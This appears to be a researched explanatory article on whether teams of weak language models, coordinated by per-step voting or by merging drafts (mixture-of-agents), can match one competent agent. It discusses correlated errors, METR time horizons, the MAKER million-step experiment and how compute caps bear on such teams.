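# Whether many coordinated weak language models can act as one competent agent

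## What counts as a weak model and as a competent agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Developers first offered these models as chatbots. They now also let models use tools such as a web browser or a command line, and they combine models by having several copies vote on an answer, or by having one model divide up a job and others do the parts. The question is whether many models, each too weak to finish a long task alone, can finish it together and so do the work of one competent agent.

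Many coordinated weak models can sometimes act as one competent agent if someone can divide the task into small steps whose results are easy to compare or check. For example, copies of one model have completed a million-step task by voting on every step. There is much less evidence that weak models can do open-ended work that takes a person hours or days, and most of the published teams consist of models that were already strong on their own.

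### Agents, teams and compute

An *agent* is a model in a loop. The model outputs an action, a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next action, until the task ends. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, calls the surrounding program the harness. It holds the instructions, the memory, the tools and the rules for retrying and stopping. The harness affects the score, so a bad result can come from a bad harness as well as from a bad model. The review gives the example of SWE-agent, whose makers redesigned the commands and feedback through which a model edits code and found that the design changed how well the same model did.

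*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop mathematically. The agent has a history, h, of everything it has done and seen. At each step, the model maps h to an action, a = π(h), the environment returns an observation, o = E(a), and the harness adds the action and observation to h. Under this definition, an agent that rereads and criticises its own work is still one agent, because there is only one loop.

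A *team* (the literature says "multi-agent system") is two or more agents that exchange messages or whose outputs a program combines. The agents may work separately until the end, report to a coordinator, talk among themselves, or combine these approaches. A single agent works from one unbroken history, but each agent in a team has its own and must compress what the others need into messages, which loses information. Kim and colleagues call this loss a "coordination tax".

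A *weak model* is one that completes almost none of a given set of tasks when it runs alone with ordinary tools. The *competence floor* is the level of general ability below which a model does not work as an agent on a given kind of task. Both terms are relative to the task. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could write a decent essay but did much worse than humans on WebArena, a set of tasks on working websites. Zhu and Cai note that the best GPT-4 agent in the original WebArena study completed 14.41% of the tasks, while humans completed 78.24%. That result puts GPT-4 slightly above the floor for those tasks.

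A *long task* has many steps that depend on one another. Its length is either the number of steps or the time a skilled person needs. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, explains on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

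*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and *inference compute* is the number used to run it. A *compute cap* is a rule against training any single model with more than a set amount of training compute. It is stricter than the compute thresholds in some existing laws. Adding agents to a team increases the team's inference compute but not the training compute of any member, so a cap on each model might not restrict the team at all.

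### Three ways to be below the floor

Some models get a single step wrong more often than right. The per-step success rate, p, is the chance that one call to the model gets one step right. If p = 0.4 on a yes-or-no step and three copies err independently, a majority vote lowers the chance of a right answer to 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or about 0.35. With p = 0.6, the same vote raises it to about 0.65. Adding more copies makes both effects larger. When a step has many possible answers, the right answer only needs to be the most common one, so voting can help even a model with p below one half if its wrong answers are spread over many options.

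Other models get nearly every step right but still fail because the task is long. If a single error ruins the task and errors are independent, a model that gets each step right with probability p has a probability of pⁿ of completing n steps. For p = 0.99 and n = 100, that is about 0.37.

| Per-step success rate | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Chance of finishing 1,000 steps | Length finished half the time |
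|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003% | practically zero | 7 steps |
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible task about ten times longer. This is the most promising case for a team, since p is already far above one half and a vote or a check on each step can remove most of the remaining errors, if the copies don't all make the same ones. Real tasks can go better than p to the power n when an agent notices a mistake and undoes it, or worse when an unnoticed mistake causes errors in later steps. Extra agents can also add errors. Kim and colleagues estimate that teams whose agents worked separately amplified errors 17.2 times over a run, and that teams with a coordinator that checked the work amplified them 4.4 times.

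Some models cannot plan or cannot keep to a required format. If a model never produces a command that the harness accepts, a thousand copies of it won't either. If it cannot work out which part of a job comes first, its copies will mostly fail in the same way. A team can overcome this only when the missing ability comes from somewhere else, such as a plan written by a person or a stronger model. Format failures are easier to fix than planning failures, because if the model sometimes gets the format right, a simple program can reject the malformed outputs and ask again. Even with capable models, adding agents is a poor way to improve planning. Kim and colleagues tested commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on PlanCraft, a game that requires a sequence of dependent steps, and found that every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent with the same compute.

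### What a team would have to show

Papers about teams of models make three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a team beats its own members, for example when five copies of a model score 70% on a set of questions and one copy scores 60%. The second is that a team of small models matches one larger model. The third is that a team finishes long tasks that no member can finish alone, and only this claim answers the question of whether the team can act as one competent agent.

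When a team outperforms its members, the test may have consisted of short questions, where long chains of errors don't arise. According to Kim and colleagues, researchers have mostly tested teams on tasks of this kind, with no environment to act in and no feedback to respond to. They cite results on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, where five agents scored 89% and scores kept rising as the team grew. Their own six benchmarks require repeated interaction, and results there ranged from a gain of 80.8% over a single agent on financial analysis, with a coordinator, to a loss of 70.0% on PlanCraft, with agents that worked separately.

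These percentages are relative, so a gain of 80.8% would raise a model that completes 2% of tasks to 3.6%, which is still weak. Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent already solved more than about 45% of the tasks. This doesn't establish that teams suit weak models, because a model with room to improve won't necessarily improve, and their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results.

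Matching a larger model is also an inadequate standard, because the larger model may not be a competent agent either. Two systems can score the same on exam questions even if neither could spend an afternoon repairing a piece of software.

A reader needs to know how each member of a team scores when working alone on the same tasks to judge whether a result supports the claim about long tasks, because agents that each complete 40% of those tasks alone are not weak models.

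The comparison should also have a *matched budget*, meaning that the single agent may use as much computation as the team, on a longer run or on repeated attempts. Zhu and Cai point out that equal-compute comparisons have cast doubt on whether some reported gains come from the team's organisation rather than its larger inference budget. Kim and colleagues kept tools, prompts and compute the same across 260 configurations for this reason. A matched budget is not quite enough for assessing a compute cap, though. Someone trying to get round the cap may be willing to pay a hundred times more for inference, so a team that finishes the task only at enormous expense still counts.

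It also matters who supplied the plan and the checks. If a researcher wrote out the steps, or an automatic test showed the agents when they had succeeded, then part of the competence came from outside the team. This outside help may be acceptable in a factory, where someone writes a procedure once and reuses it many times, but it makes the result much weaker evidence of what the models can do on a new problem.

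### The time horizon as a yardstick

The best-known measure of a single agent's competence is METR's 50% time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on every task and fits a curve for the chance of success, P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log H − log t))), where t is the human time, H is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t = H, the chance is one half. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent takes or how long it can safely be left alone.

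The 50% success rate is an average over tasks with very different success rates. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. With more attempts and a good way to check the results, a team of copies could complete the tasks in the last group, but it would gain little on those where every attempt failed.

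Horizons have grown quickly. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The confidence interval for the last figure was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the suite had too few hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took a person 8 hours or longer (METR, 2026). When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

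In November, METR published an update that uses longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that puts the latest reading for a single frontier model at about one human work week, for models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This figure is rough because it is well past the 16-hour line and so depends on the new tasks. METR also notes in the update's full title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

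Succeeding half the time is also a low bar, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at about 4 hours for 80% success, compared with roughly 16 hours for 50%. If the chance of error were constant per hour of work, a 16-hour horizon at 50% would imply about 5 hours at 80% and 14 minutes at 99%. METR does not publish a 99% figure because measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

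Ordinary work is harder for agents than METR's test suite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed on their own 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That puts the 50% point at a few hours at most, far less than a week. Some of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an insider would be quicker. Some of it arises because ordinary work requires more judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations of AI systems for METR's November update, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. A week on METR's scale therefore means a week of fairly well-defined work, most of it software.

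The scale is also uneven at the lower end, where weak models fall. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A team that raises a weak model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore achieved much less than one that raises it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

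## Voting among copies of one model

In the simplest kind of team, a program sends the same prompt to many copies of one model and keeps the most common answer. The copies never see each other's work. Their answers can differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how much. Voting differs from methods such as Self-MoA, in which a model merges several of its own drafts into a new answer.

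Wang and colleagues introduced this kind of voting in 2023 as self-consistency. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) reports that it raised scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 17.9 percentage points. In 2024, Li, Zhang and colleagues claimed in *More Agents Is All You Need* that accuracy keeps rising as more copies vote. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, contrast that claim with eight papers that found diminishing or negative returns from larger teams, although those papers mostly studied agents that debate one another. Whether more voters help depends on how often each copy is right and whether the copies make the same mistakes.

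### One vote on a whole answer

The basic result dates from 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet considered voters choosing between two answers, where each voter is right with probability p. If p is above one half and the voters err independently, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If p is below one half, that chance falls towards zero instead. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, notes that this guarantee requires idealised conditions, in particular independent voters.

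If an odd number of voters, n, are each independently right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right is the sum of C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ over every j from (n + 1)/2 to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j voters are right. When 101 voters are each right 60% of the time, an average of 60.6 vote for the right answer, with a standard deviation of 4.9. The majority is wrong only when the count falls about two standard deviations or more below that average, which happens about 2% of the time, so the majority is right about 98% of the time. If the voters are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

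The size of the lead shows how far to trust a particular result. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority leading by d votes is right as 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ), regardless of the number of voters. If each voter is right 70% of the time (p = 0.7), a panel of 14 is right 94% of the time overall, but only about 84% of the time when it splits 8 to 6. Two voters who agree are just as reliable as that 8-to-6 majority, because they also lead by two. A program can therefore keep asking copies until one answer is far enough ahead, instead of fixing the number of copies in advance.

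When a question has many possible answers, the right one only has to be the most common to win the vote. Suppose copies give the right answer 30% of the time and no wrong answer more than 10% of the time. A large enough vote will almost always pick the right answer. But if they give one wrong answer 35% of the time, a large vote will almost always pick that one instead.

Bertalanič and Fortuna found a case of the first kind with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. Alone, it solved about 10% of the problems in GSM-Hard, which are word problems with free-form numeric answers. When each copy reviewed its own answer twice before the vote, the team solved about 28%. Bertalanič and Fortuna credit the gain to the repeated review, and add that the wrong answers were scattered enough for the right one to win with far less than half of the votes.

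### Errors that copies share

Copies of a model break Condorcet's assumption because their chance of being right varies from question to question, even though their answers to any one question are independent. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on average, but 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest. A majority vote of 101 copies is then almost always right on the first half and almost always wrong on the second, so it scores about 50%, compared with 60% for a single copy.

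The usual measure of this effect is the correlation between the errors of two copies, r. If a mistake by one copy makes a mistake by the other no more likely, r is 0, and if they always fail on the same questions, r is 1. The average of n votes then varies (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times as much as a single vote, whereas the average of n independent votes varies 1/n times as much. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

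effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

At r = 0.3, ten copies are equivalent to 2.7 independent voters and a hundred are equivalent to 3.3. Adding more copies can't raise this number above 1/r, which is also about 3.3. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proves a similar limit for panels of models that grade other models' work, if every pair of judges has the same positive correlation.

The table shows how well 101 copies of a model do when they vote on questions with two possible answers. The model is right 60% of the time on average, and the result depends on how its accuracy varies between questions.

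| Accuracy of one copy on each question | r | Effective votes | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 0 | 101 | 98% |
| 70% on half, 50% on half | 0.04 | 20 | 75% |
| 90% on half, 30% on half | 0.375 | 2.6 | 50% |
| 100% on six in ten, 0% on four in ten | 1 | 1 | 60% |

A correlation of only 0.04 lowers the majority's accuracy by 23 points. The effective number of votes measures how much information the votes carry, but it doesn't determine the majority's accuracy. In the table, 2.6 effective votes give lower accuracy than one.

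Bertalanič and Fortuna studied 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B. They measured agreement between the copies' answers, a quantity related to r, and converted it into an effective team size with the same formula. On MMLU-Hard, a set of difficult four-choice exam questions, the copies agreed so often that the effective size could never exceed about 1.1. On GSM-Hard, where an answer can be any number, 30 copies that voted without any review had an effective size of about 4.7. The measure includes agreement on right answers, so it overstates how much the copies share errors. Still, voting can change very little when nearly all the copies give the same answer. When copies reviewed their own answers, the study found that three to five were enough on tasks where the model was already right more than half the time, and about ten on harder ones.

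Replacing the copies with different models helps less than it would if the models' errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random, and 42% of the time on the second, compared with 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. According to Kim, Garg and colleagues, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a different measure of similarity. This slightly favors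 teams of weak models, whose errors should overlap less than those of strong ones.

These agreement rates leave out how often both models fail on the same question, so they are not values of r. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r directly for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority answer of 100 human annotators counted as correct. Each model was wrong on 28% to 36% of the items. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected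 from independent voters with the same error rates.

Some of those items are matters of judgement, and the annotators often disagreed. But Kohli found only 2.67 effective votes even on the items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, and 1.99 on a separate test with fixed right answers. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature to 0.5 made almost no difference.

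Patel and colleagues at Lyzr, a company that sells agent software, report much lower correlations on office tasks such as checking invoices: 0.42 between copies of one model, 0.18 when the temperature varied, and about 0.08 between model families. The tasks may explain the gap between 0.08 and Kohli's 0.39. If one copy misreads a number on an invoice, another probably won't, so voting removes the error. But a wrong idea about what a sentence implies comes from training, and many models share much of their training data, so voting confirms it.

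### A vote on every step

Condorcet's theorem concerns a single decision, but a long task contains many. Voting only on the final result of a long task does little good. At p = 0.99, a model completes 1,000 steps without error so rarely that a hundred copies would probably produce no correct result to vote for. Voting on each step can correct an error before later steps build on it.

In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann showed that the same idea can make a computer reliable even if each of its parts sometimes fails. His method carried every signal on a bundle of wires and restored the bundle to its majority value after each operation, so that errors did not accumulate. It works if the parts fail rarely enough and independently of each other.

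*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that applies this principle to language models. Each copy handles only one step. A program gives it the instructions, the current state of the task and the previous action, and prompts it for the next action and the resulting state. The program discards replies that are too long or that break the required format. It counts the remaining replies until one answer has k more votes than any other, accepts that answer, and writes the new state into the prompt for the next step.

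The chance that a step comes out right follows from a short argument. Suppose each valid reply is right with probability p and that all wrong replies give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains b wrong votes, it contains b + k right ones, and its probability is pᵇ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ᵇ. Now reverse every vote. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is (1 − p)ᵇ⁺ᵏpᵇ. Whatever b is, the second probability is ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times the first. A wrong win is therefore ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times as likely as a right win, and the right answer wins the step with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). This is the same formula as for a majority that leads by d votes, with k in place of d. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all s of them right is

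success = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

Each vote is one model call, which raises the right answer's lead by one with probability p and lowers it by one with probability 1 − p. The lead grows by 2p − 1 per call on average, so reaching a lead of k takes about k/(2p − 1) calls. The table applies both formulas to a task of 1,048,575 steps, the length Meyerson and colleagues chose.

| Per-step success rate, p | Required lead, k | Calls per step | Chance of finishing all 1,048,575 steps |
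|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3 | 3 | 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 2 | 2 | practically zero |
| 0.99 | 3 | 3 | 34% |
| 0.99 | 4 | 4 | 99% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 10 | 98% |
| 0.6 | 42 | 210 | 96% |

When one call has a 99% chance of getting a step right (p = 0.99), requiring a lead of one more vote raises the chance of finishing the task from 34% to 99%. At p = 0.6 the task is still possible, but it takes about 220 million calls. If p = 0.4 and the other 60% of calls all give the same wrong answer, requiring a larger lead lowers the chance of getting the step right, from 40% with one call to 23% with a lead of three votes and 2% with a lead of ten.

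A model with a 60% chance of getting each step right could, in theory, finish a million-step task if enough copies voted on every step. An average of 60% across steps is not enough, because a single step that the model usually gets wrong is enough to ruin the task.

### Why each call should take only one step

Raising the required lead, k, by one vote makes a wrong answer less likely to win by a factor of p/(1 − p), which is 99 when p = 0.99 and 1.5 when p = 0.6. A task ten times as long has the same chance of being finished only if each step fails a tenth as often. At p = 0.6 this takes about six more votes, whether the task grows from a thousand steps to ten thousand or from a million to ten million, so k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. For a 95% chance of finishing at p = 0.6, k is 25 for a thousand steps and 42 for a million. Each step takes a number of calls proportional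 to ln s, so the total number of calls grows as s ln s. The copies that vote on a step can run at the same time, so the time to finish grows only in proportion to s.

The cost of a task rises exponentially with the number of steps, m, that each call has to return. Two replies count as votes for the same answer only if they match on all m steps. A reply gets every step right with probability pᵐ, and most wrong replies differ from one another. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that a reply supports either the right answer or its closest rival, which has one wrong step, with probability pᵐ + (1 − p)pᵐ⁻¹ = pᵐ⁻¹. All other replies are wasted, so the cost rises by a factor of roughly 1/pᵐ⁻¹.

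At p = 0.99, asking for ten steps per call adds about 9% to the cost. Asking for 100 multiplies it by 2.7, and asking for 1,000 multiplies it by about 23,000. For a weaker model with p = 0.6, asking for just ten steps per call multiplies the number of calls needed for each useful vote by about 100. Weaker models therefore need smaller steps, and somebody has to find a way to divide the task into them.

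### The million-step run

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which leading models, working alone, reliably solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks (at most 63 moves) but failed almost every time with more.

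For the run, the researchers used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. They first tested several models on randomly chosen steps and calculated what each would cost over the whole puzzle. OpenAI's o3-mini made fewer errors but would have cost far more, and gpt-4.1-nano would also have cost more, despite its lower price per word. Each model's error rate stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, so the small samples were a fair guide to the full task.

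The calculation gave k = 3 as the lead needed for a 95% chance of success. By the formula, that lead is enough only if the model errs on fewer than about 0.37% of steps. So gpt-4.1-mini was right on more than 99.6% of steps, and it was weak on this task only because the task was so long.

MAKER solved the puzzle without an error. It used at least three calls for each step, or more than 3.1 million in total, and the number of undecided steps fell exponentially after the third round of voting. A single agent with the same budget would still have had almost no chance of solving it. Even with an error rate of one in a thousand, the chance of completing a million steps correctly without voting is about e⁻¹⁰⁴⁹, and the chance would remain negligible over three million attempts.

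The result depended on copies making different mistakes. Before the main run, the researchers had gpt-4.1-mini answer the same 10,000 sampled steps twice, and it got no step wrong both times. This is limited evidence, because an error rate of about one in a thousand gives only about ten errors per run, and with a correlation of 0.3, only about three of them would have recurred. The full run is better evidence, because on the order of a thousand first replies must have been wrong, and voting corrected all of them.

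However, two copies sometimes failed on the same step. If all steps had been equally hard, the first two votes would both have been wrong on one or two steps at most, but the researchers counted many more when they accepted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. Replies longer than about 700 tokens (word fragments) were right only about 90% of the time. In one of them, the model misapplied a rule early on, found three moves where there should have been one, and repeated itself until it ran out of space. Discarding long and malformed replies hardly changed the average error rate, but it removed many cases where two copies failed on the same step.

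Step 10,241 took 18 rounds. The correct move was to put disk 2 on top of disk 13. The copies that answered wrongly read one of the pegs from the wrong end, mistook disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk, and moved disk 13 to that peg, which the rules forbid. They then disagreed about where disk 13 ended up, so their votes were split between two answers. The right answer won, and its lead grew when the researchers drew more samples afterwards. There was no obvious reason why this step was harder than the others. On a longer or less uniform task, a wrong answer could easily win a step like this, and Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that one step with an abnormally high error rate can cause the whole process to fail. They suggest rewording the prompt for each copy so that the same phrasing doesn't lead all the copies into error.

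### Who supplied the plan

The main objection to the experiment is that the researchers had already done the difficult part. Every prompt contained the strategy, which was to move disk 1 to the next peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve disk 1, and otherwise to make the only legal move that does not involve disk 1. The researchers also made each step a single move, so each copy only had to apply a two-line rule to a position it could see in full. The program that read the replies rejected any position in which a disk was missing or appeared twice.

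Kar and Kumar (2025) argue in *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving for Robust Long Horizon Tasks* that MAKER assumes the boundaries between steps are known in advance, when in real work they are irregular and have to be discovered. They also object that MAKER gets its reliability from brute-force sampling and never learns from experience. Their alternative trains thousands of small agents on easier moves before harder ones, but it also relies on knowing the step boundaries in advance. Like MAKER, it was tested on the Towers of Hanoi, with a fixed place for each move of the solution, and a larger model helped with the uncertain cases.

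Meyerson and colleagues reply that they meant to test execution (following a plan), not insight (coming up with one). Experiments usually mix the two, which makes it hard to tell which one failed, so they supplied the strategy to separate them. They add that models most often propose this same strategy when they have to find their own. They concede that a short program can solve the puzzle, but say they wanted to test how well systems built from language models cope as the number of steps grows, not to produce solutions.

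The reply is fair but incomplete. The experiment shows that copies of a model can together follow a known procedure for a million steps, which no model could do alone without tools. But the paper also calls the result a "multi-agent advantage", meaning that a team solved a problem that a single agent cannot, and this is true only because the single agent had no tools. An agent with a command line could probably write the well-known program for the puzzle and finish in seconds. The models' ability to propose the strategy is also weak evidence about planning, because the Towers of Hanoi is one of the most famous puzzles in computing.

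In one small test in the same paper, the models chose the steps themselves. Copies of gpt-4.1-mini filled every role in multiplying two five-digit or two six-digit numbers. Several copies proposed ways to split the problem into two simpler ones and a rule for combining the results, and other copies voted on the proposals. The system split each part again, down to a fixed depth, then voted on the answers as it recombined them. Accuracy rose with the number of votes, reaching 100% on the five-digit problems and 95% on the six-digit ones, well above what the model managed alone. So copies of a small model can both divide a task and carry out the parts. However, long multiplication is a textbook procedure that appears in every model's training data, and it takes dozens of steps rather than thousands. Meyerson and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and leave open whether there are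 important problems that nobody can feasibly break into small enough steps.

Open-ended work raises two more difficulties. MAKER passes only the current position and the last move from one step to the next. That is enough for a puzzle, but not for work such as debugging, which depends on remembering earlier attempts. The vote also requires answers to match exactly. If there are several good ways to write the next paragraph or fix a bug, the copies may give different answers that are all correct, and none takes the lead.

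Patel and colleagues tried to avoid the matching problem. In their system, a model divides the job into small actions, several models carry out each action, and a program groups answers with similar meanings before counting the votes. If the largest group has less than 60% of the votes, the system collects more answers, up to 13. They report that on invoices, customer support tickets and contracts, the error rate per action fell from 5% for a single GPT-4o-mini to 0.11% with five votes and 3.4 in a million with up to 13.

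There are good reasons to doubt these figures. The five-vote result is almost exactly what the formula for independent errors predicts (0.116%), although Patel and colleagues report that errors are correlated. Their model of correlation treats the voters as a single voter a fraction r of the time, so voting can never bring the error rate below r times the error rate of one model. At r = 0.08 and a 5% error rate, that floor is 0.4%, or 4,000 in a million, more than a thousand times the rate they claim. They also state that the design could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but this appears to be an algebra mistake, because solving their inequality for r gives a limit close to zero.

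## Combining answers from different models

When good answers rarely match, as with essays or programs, one model can read all the answers and write a new one instead of counting votes. In June 2024, Wang, Wang and colleagues proposed a layered version of this idea in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*. Their method can use copies of one model, but they built it mainly to combine different models, hoping each would have knowledge the others lacked.

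### How mixture-of-agents works

In the first layer, several models (the proposers) each answer the user's question without seeing one another's work. A program pastes all the drafts into a new prompt, together with the question, an instruction to merge them into one better answer, and a warning that some may be wrong. Each model in the second layer receives this prompt and writes a new draft. In the last layer, a single model (the aggregator) reads the latest drafts and writes the answer that the user sees. The main version used six open models in each of the first two layers and one aggregator in the third, so each answer took 13 model calls.

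The aggregator can use parts of several drafts. When a user asked about the song "Smooth", one draft described it as a collaboration between Rob Thomas and Santana, another mentioned its 12 weeks at the top of the American chart, and the final answer included both facts. When Wang and colleagues had the same aggregator choose the best draft instead of writing a new one, the results were much worse. But an aggregator can also discard a correct answer that most drafts share, which a majority vote would have kept.

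Mixture-of-agents combines trained models through ordinary text and needs no further training. The similarly named "mixture-of-experts" is a design for the inside of a single model. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small gating network gives each sub-network j a weight Gⱼ(x) for the input x, and the layer outputs Σ Gⱼ(x)Eⱼ(x) + x, where Eⱼ(x) is the output of sub-network j. Developers train the gate and the sub-networks together, and no sub-network can answer a question alone.

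The main result came from AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 compares each reply with one from an earlier version of GPT-4, and a system's score is the share of comparisons it wins, adjusted for reply length. The mixture of open models scored 65.1%. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest flagship, scored 57.5%, and the best of the mixture's six models scored 51.3% on its own.

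AlpacaEval measures which of two systems' single replies a judge prefers. The tested system doesn't have to use tools, act on its answer or recover from a mistake. Two years later, the comparison is mainly of historical interest, and even at the time the benchmark was a poor guide to general ability. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 with only 9 billion parameters scored 76.7% on its own.

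### Six drafts from the best model

Li and colleagues tested whether the gain came from using different models. They kept the same aggregator, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, but gave it six drafts from the best proposer, WizardLM-2-8x22B, instead of one draft from each of six models. This method, which they call Self-MoA, scored 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for the six-model mixture and 53.1% for WizardLM alone. Both ways of merging drafts beat WizardLM alone, but the gain was about twice as large when all the drafts came from WizardLM.

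Wang and colleagues had reported the opposite, with 61.3% for six different proposers and 56.7% for six drafts from one model. They did not name the model, and Li and colleagues suspected it was a weak one. Another table in Wang and colleagues' paper, the first on mixtures, supports this suspicion. It lists the same 56.7% for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat as the only proposer but 63.8% for WizardLM, so the paper apparently already contained a case where one model's drafts beat the mixture.

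However, the model that writes the best drafts is not necessarily the best at combining them. WizardLM was a poor aggregator, scoring 52.9% when it merged the drafts of all six models, compared with 61.3% for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat.

### Quality against diversity

A draft from a second model helps if it is right where the first model is wrong. If it is wrong where the first model is right, the aggregator has one more error to reject. To measure the balance, Li and colleagues tried about 70 combinations of proposers and temperatures on each of three tests: MMLU (exam questions), CRUX (working out the inputs and outputs of short Python functions) and MATH (competition problems). Quality, q, was the average accuracy of the six proposers, and diversity, d, was the effective number of distinct responses among the six. They then fitted a straight-line relationship:

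score = αq + βd + γ

With quality (q) and diversity (d) measured in standard deviations, the coefficient for quality (α) was 2.6 on MMLU, 4.5 on CRUX and 4.7 on MATH, and the coefficient for diversity (β) was 1.8, 1.4 and 2.8. More diversity helped when quality stayed the same, but an equivalent rise in quality helped more on every test. In practice the two conflict, because any different model added to a team that already has the best model will be worse than that model.

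Li and colleagues showed the conflict in an experiment with a general model (Qwen2-7B-Instruct), a coding model (DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite-Instruct) and a maths model (Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct). They tried 13 mixed teams of six proposers, and the general model merged the drafts in every team.

| System | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model alone | 66.2% | 36.3% | 53.8% |
| Coding model alone | 60.9% | 49.5% | 53.8% |
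| Maths model alone | 54.4% | 27.9% | 69.6% |
| Best mixed team on each test | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| Six drafts from the test's best model, merged by the general model | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |
| Six drafts from the test's best model, merged by that model | 69.0% | 52.6% | 69.8% |

On CRUX and MATH, all 13 mixed teams scored below the best specialist working alone. The best mixed team on CRUX used three drafts from the coding model and three from the maths model. It scored 47.0%, well above the two models' average of 38.7% but below the coding model alone. On MMLU, 11 of the 13 teams beat the best single model. The aggregator was also the strongest team member on that benchmark, which probably made it better at recognising bad drafts.

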